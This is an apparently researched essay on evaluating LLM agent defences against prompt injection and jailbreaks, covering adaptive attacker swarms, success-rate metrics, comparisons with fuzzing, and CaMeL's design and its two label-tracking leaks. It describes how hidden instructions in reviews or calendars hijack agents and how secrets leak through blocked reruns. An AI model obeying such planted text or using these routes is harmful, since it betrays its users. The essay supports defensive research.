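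Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an internal adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a success rate of 1%. That is the percentage of attacks that worked, whereas Gray Swan's 63% is the percentage of cases in which at least one of 100 attempts worked. If each attempt counted as one attack, a 1% rate could mean one success in every environment.

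For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing and added new rounds of automated attacks. The re-runs check that known weaknesses remain fixed, and the new attacks can find others. In a separate post, OpenAI gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's rates over repeated attempts.

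Developers also use automated attackers in training, which creates a new way to overfit. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red and used it while training GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reports that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, Sol failed one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Schneier on Security reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

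One would expect this pattern if Sol had learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in particular. But OpenAI's test used direct injections, while Gray Swan's hides injections in data the agent reads, so the training may not have covered the second kind. The Gray Swan figures also come from a competitor's system card.

### A stronger attacker for newer models

By late 2026, even human-written attacks rarely worked on newer models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Even attacks adapted closely to their original target become a fixed list when testers replay them on a later model.

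Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents with a total of 320 attempts per case. They tested it on 100 artificial tasks, with Google's defences outside the model switched off. The table shows the share of cases in which each Gemini model resisted the first 150 attempts.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---:|---:|
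| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared perfectly secure against the weaker attacker. When another copy of Argon attacked it, it resisted 87% of the time, and 66% over the full 320 attempts. The stronger attacker lowered every model's score but barely changed their order, unlike the change of attack that reversed the ranking of BCT and ACT. A weak adaptive attack can therefore rank models reasonably well but still greatly overstate how safe they are.

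The attackers' goals in this test were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording made-up health readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose them so that a model couldn't score well just by recognising harm. Their attacker may therefore succeed less often with plainly malicious goals. They also ran a weaker attacker on the 80 AgentDojo cases that Nasr and colleagues had used, with only 25 queries per case and all of Google's defences switched on. It broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six cases. The 2025 search attacker had broken an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 80, half of them within 13 queries. The attackers and safeguards differed, but such a large change suggests that some of the improvement since 2025 extends beyond the old templates.

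## Where the comparison with bug-finding tools holds and where it fails

Developers of language-model defences have run into several problems that developers of bug finders faced earlier. Both groups have used public test cases to develop their tools. SonarSource worked through its analyser's errors on the OWASP Benchmark, and He and colleagues trained their defence RETA on AgentDyn. A narrow technique can also score well on a suite with little variety. A list of constants was enough to do well on LAVA-M, where every bug had the same kind of trigger, and a filter built from a single prompt cut AgentDojo's attack success rate to zero.

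New test cases can reveal both problems. Dictionaries mostly stopped working when LAVA's creators replaced the constant with an equation. PISanitizer, which had done well on three agent suites, made no difference on WASP. Geng and colleagues recommend that developers routinely test a defence on several benchmarks.

Large programs and machine-learning models are also hard to test for similar reasons. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that both can be hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably. But a model performs a statistical task, so some errors are normal, and a defender who sees one may not know whether an attack or an unusual input caused it. Other differences limit the comparison too, though each has exceptions.

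### Attackers respond to a defence

Running a fuzzer doesn't change the bugs in a program. A fuzzer's score on a suite therefore estimates an average, the share of all comparable bugs that it would find:

A = E[f(b)], with b drawn from P,

where P is the population of bugs, and f(b) is 1 if the fuzzer finds bug b and 0 if it doesn't.

An attacker can study a language-model defence before choosing an input. The defender needs to know whether any permitted attack works, which is a maximum:

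W = max s(a) over all a in S,

where S is the set of permitted attacks, and s(a) is 1 if attack a succeeds and 0 if it fails. A single successful attack makes W equal to 1, even if millions of others fail. A good average therefore guarantees little about the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness to an adversary as separate from ordinary performance, because an adversary can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

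Most adaptive tests combine the two quantities. AutoAttack looks for a harmful change to each image and then averages over the images, and Nasr and colleagues did much the same with AgentDojo cases. For n cases, such tests try to estimate

R = (1/n) Σᵢ max sᵢ(a) over all a in Sᵢ.

Nobody can try every attack in Sᵢ, so these tests tend to understate R.

A fixed attack can't measure the worst case, however elaborate it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain that any attack that ignores the defence produces inputs from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them, which gives the defender a large advantage whenever the attacker has to move first.

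However, the people who exploit bugs do respond to bug-finding tools. An attacker can run the same public fuzzer as a program's developers, set aside what it finds, and search by other means for what it misses. Someone trying to slip a vulnerability into an open-source project could likewise run the project's static analyser on each draft until it raised no warning. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware authors can change a program in any way that preserves its harmful function, and that companies often deploy statistical detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them.

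Many attackers, however, don't adapt much. Gilmer and colleagues complained that most research on image defences assumed an attacker who starts from a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They could find no real system whose attackers had to make their changes undetectable. For example, someone who wants to stop self-driving cars from recognising a stop sign can knock the sign over. Real attackers often lack expertise in machine learning and look for the easiest method, so a detector that recognises only known malware may still be worth running.

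Old jailbreaks have some value as test cases for the same reason. Copying a published prompt takes almost no effort, so a defence that fails against one has a weakness that anybody can exploit. Developers can also rerun the list on each new version as a regression test, to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. It is less clear how many real attackers only copy prompts, so developers can't use a low attack success rate on such a list to estimate real-world risk.

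Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues that assuming an attacker is always present can be as unrealistic as assuming there is never one. Suppose a defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains d points on attacked ones. It improves overall accuracy only if attacked inputs make up more than

c / (c + d)

of the total. For one image defence, the threshold was 7.1%. That figure depends on the attack in the test, since a stronger one could reduce the gain d and raise the threshold.

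### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in one case out of ten, and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but after 300 attempts at each case, the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of cases. Repeating similar wording also helps less than trying something new, because whatever stopped one attempt will probably stop a similar one.

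Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which the security company LaunchSafe quotes in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, show the same effect as CAISI's repeated attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded in 99% of cases, but this happened in only 63%.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success may rise with each try. The operator can also respond. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media company might ban someone the first time they try to upload a forbidden image, which would make an assumption of 300 attempts far too pessimistic.

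### What partial success is worth

A fuzzer that finds 60% of a program's bugs is useful because the program has a limited number of bugs, and developers can permanently fix the ones it finds. Attackers can always write more text, so a defence that blocks 60% of attacks may achieve little if they can keep trying until something gets through.

The contrast weakens if an attacker needs only one bug. Take a program with ten exploitable bugs, and a fuzzer that finds each one with an independent chance of 60%. The chance that it finds all ten is

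0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

A fuzzer will almost certainly miss some exploitable bugs, but it makes the attacker search harder for them. A partial defence for a language model can help in the same way. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% on one model. If a company blocked each attacker after five attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would fall from about 44% to 2%.

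Blocking attackers is harder when the attack is a hidden instruction on a web page. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants one text, such as a hotel review, that many people's agents will read. The attacker doesn't know what those users have asked for, and sees only the successes, such as payments arriving in an account. If 10,000 agents read the review and it works on 1% of them, the attacker hijacks about 100. A defence that halved that rate would spare about 50 users, even though it would still have failed in the worst case.

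### Attacks in language have no agreed limit

The usual CIFAR-10 test limits how far an attacker may change an image, which makes results comparable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the lack of a similar limit for language models makes robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. A jailbreak can be any text of almost any length. If every prompt that produces forbidden text counts as an attack, then asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied also counts, even though the user gains nothing from it.

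An unlimited choice of inputs isn't a problem in itself. Fuzzers have it too, and nobody needs to restrict them, because a program should never corrupt its own memory, whatever bytes it receives. Language tests often lack an equally clear rule about outcomes. For example, whether an agent should follow an instruction in an email depends on what the user asked it to do.

An agreed limit can also describe the wrong threat. Gilmer and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within the usual limit. That limit made defences easy to compare, but a real attacker would have no reason to obey it. When the researchers altered only the background of each image and left the digit legible, the attack succeeded every time. They also drew random lines across the images, which took a median of six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model.

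Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that researchers have moved on from toy problems to real ones. One could define toy problems for language too, such as jailbreaks that add only a fixed-length prefix. Rando and colleagues recommend such narrow, formal problems to researchers who want to understand robustness, but accept that attacks on real systems are worth demonstrating because they reveal actual dangers. Some tests already partly limit the attacker. In AutoDojo, for example, the attacker can change only the text inserted into a document.

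### Checking whether an attack succeeded

A crash is clear evidence that a program has failed, whereas deciding whether a model's answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence includes an output filter that resembles the judge, the defence can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. People without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

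These problems mostly affect jailbreak tests. AgentDojo checks outcomes with ordinary code instead, and Rando and colleagues agree that success in prompt injection can often be measured directly.

Bug finding also requires difficult judgements, such as how many bugs lie behind thousands of crashing inputs or whether a static analyser's warning is right. Many memory errors cause no crash unless the tester adds a detector. In both fields, the easiest tests to trust are those where software can check the outcome.

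### How long a secret test stays useful

Test makers can keep their test cases secret, as AILuminate does with its prompts and Rode0day did with its target programs until each round began. A secret set of organic bugs should stay informative longer than a secret set of attacks on language models. Programmers keep making many of the same mistakes, so the set will still resemble the bugs that a fuzzer encounters next year. Attackers on language models drop methods that stop working, so last year's attacks become less representative even if nobody leaks them.

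This argument is plausible, but it is based on how the tests work, not on measurements of how quickly they go out of date. Bug sets also go out of date, because years of fuzzing have removed many of the easy bugs from popular programs. An old set may therefore be easier than the software that fuzzers now search. Repeated scoring gradually reveals information about either kind of secret set.

A list of recent attacks is also more useful if the operator can update the defence quickly. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish defences that have to anticipate future attacks from those that only need to respond to current ones. They praise a spam filter designed to catch the deliberate misspellings that spammers commonly used at the time, even though it could not stop every future trick. If an operator retrains a safety classifier every few weeks, a regularly renewed list can measure how well the operator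 keeps up. It is much less informative about a model that users download and never update.

### The faults of adaptive tests

Adaptive tests come closer to measuring the worst case, but their results depend heavily on the attacker. Five published results for PIGuard, the classifier that screens an agent's incoming data, illustrate the problem:

| Test | Cases | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
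| Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% |
| He and colleagues | 40 vulnerable AgentDojo cases, with Qwen3-4B | 50.0% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 80 AgentDojo cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% |
| Geng and colleagues | Their own datasets | 79% |

The attackers differ, as well as the models and cases. AutoDojo tries six new texts for each of the attacker's goals, and each text has to work across many user requests. The search attacker that Nasr and colleagues used could make up to 800 queries per case. Some attackers are also much better than others with the same number of trials. When Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks as many trials as AutoDojo, the best of them succeeded 5.7% of the time against a filter called DataFilter, compared with 33.4% for AutoDojo.

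The budget can also determine whether a test shows any difference between models. Deep and colleagues tried to extract three secrets from each of three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all of their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually revealed all of its secrets too. A ten-round test would have favoured Claude, while a longer pass-or-fail test would have given all three models the same result.

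A failed attack is especially hard to interpret because either a strong defence or a weak attacker can explain it. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, handles this well. Its developers tried an adaptive attacker that learns from its successes, but the attacker received no useful signal. They left those runs out of their evidence and claimed robustness only to static attacks.

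LaunchSafe's test of Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a policy, understated how often an adaptive attack can succeed. With an agent built on a small open model, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent, and LaunchSafe's adaptive attack only 2.6%. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so the true adaptive rate can't be below 4.2%. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. The likely explanation, which LaunchSafe gives, is that its disguised wording made the agent itself less likely to comply. AutoDojo's rate also falls below the static rate in some cases, because its rules require the final text to differ from every attack it started with. Counting a case as broken if either the static or the adaptive attack works would avoid the problem.

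Adaptive tests that rely on people are hard to repeat, and Ma and colleagues criticise the work of Nasr and colleagues for this. Automated attackers are easier to share, but developers can fit their defences to them, as happened with some image defences and AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues have published their attacker and a library of the texts it produced. The library is a new fixed list, and the attacker is also a fixed procedure unless people keep adding methods to it, which its design allows.

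As a compromise, Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping whole families of changes out of training and testing the defence on those. Fomin's classifier experiments similarly left out one dataset at a time. The results are easier to compare than those of an open-ended search, and they show whether a defence works on unfamiliar inputs. But Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't show what an intelligent attacker could find.

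Rando and colleagues doubt that the field has made much progress on the worst case. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that this mostly reflects better average performance. In 2026 results, Gemini 4 Argon resisted a strong adaptive attacker in 66% of cases, which complicates that view but doesn't refute it, because the attacker still succeeded in the other 34%.

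### CaMeL and the limits of a design guarantee

A defence's security claim can also rest on how the system works, rather than on how many attacks have failed. A prominent example is CaMeL, a 2025 system whose designers include AgentDojo's first author, Edoardo Debenedetti. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and never directly reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but can't call tools.

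*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the approach with a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The privileged model writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. Ordinary software then runs the program. In CaMeL, this software also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against a policy before a sensitive tool call.

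A hidden instruction in the calendar can't add a step to the program, however it is worded, because the model that wrote the program never saw it. LaunchSafe compares such designs with the standard remedy for SQL injection, which sets the structure of a database command before inserting the user's text. For attacks that try to add an action, the guarantee applies to the maximum W, not just to an average.

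The restriction leaves several things uncovered:

- An injection can still change the content of a permitted action. In the calendar example, it could alter the body of the email to the boss.
- CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is on text, such as a document that leads to a misleading summary.
- Some tasks require untrusted text to determine the action, as when a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker may deceive the user, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought.
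- The system trusts the user's request, which may contain text that the user pasted from a hostile source.
- Somebody has to write correct policies. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that several transfers of data may each be permitted but do harm in combination.

The protection also makes the agent less able to complete its tasks. According to LaunchSafe's summary of the published results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within the threats it covers succeeded. The loss was greater in later tests. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but on four of five models it also impaired the agent's ordinary work more than any other defence did. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking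 tasks.

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of secret data. CaMeL updates a variable's secrecy label only when the program changes the variable, so an unchanged variable can reveal a secret while still labeled "public". The other leak comes from the code that reruns a program after a policy has blocked it. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and the tracking doesn't cover reruns, so the bits can add up.

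These are ordinary software flaws, of a kind researchers have known about for decades. The comparison with bug finding holds well here, because developers can look for the flaws by examining the code, and a repair removes them whatever wording an attacker uses. Garby and colleagues went further and built an agent on a system whose label tracking they had proved correct with a proof checker. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers how the system handles labels, but people still have to decide which data to trust and which actions to allow.
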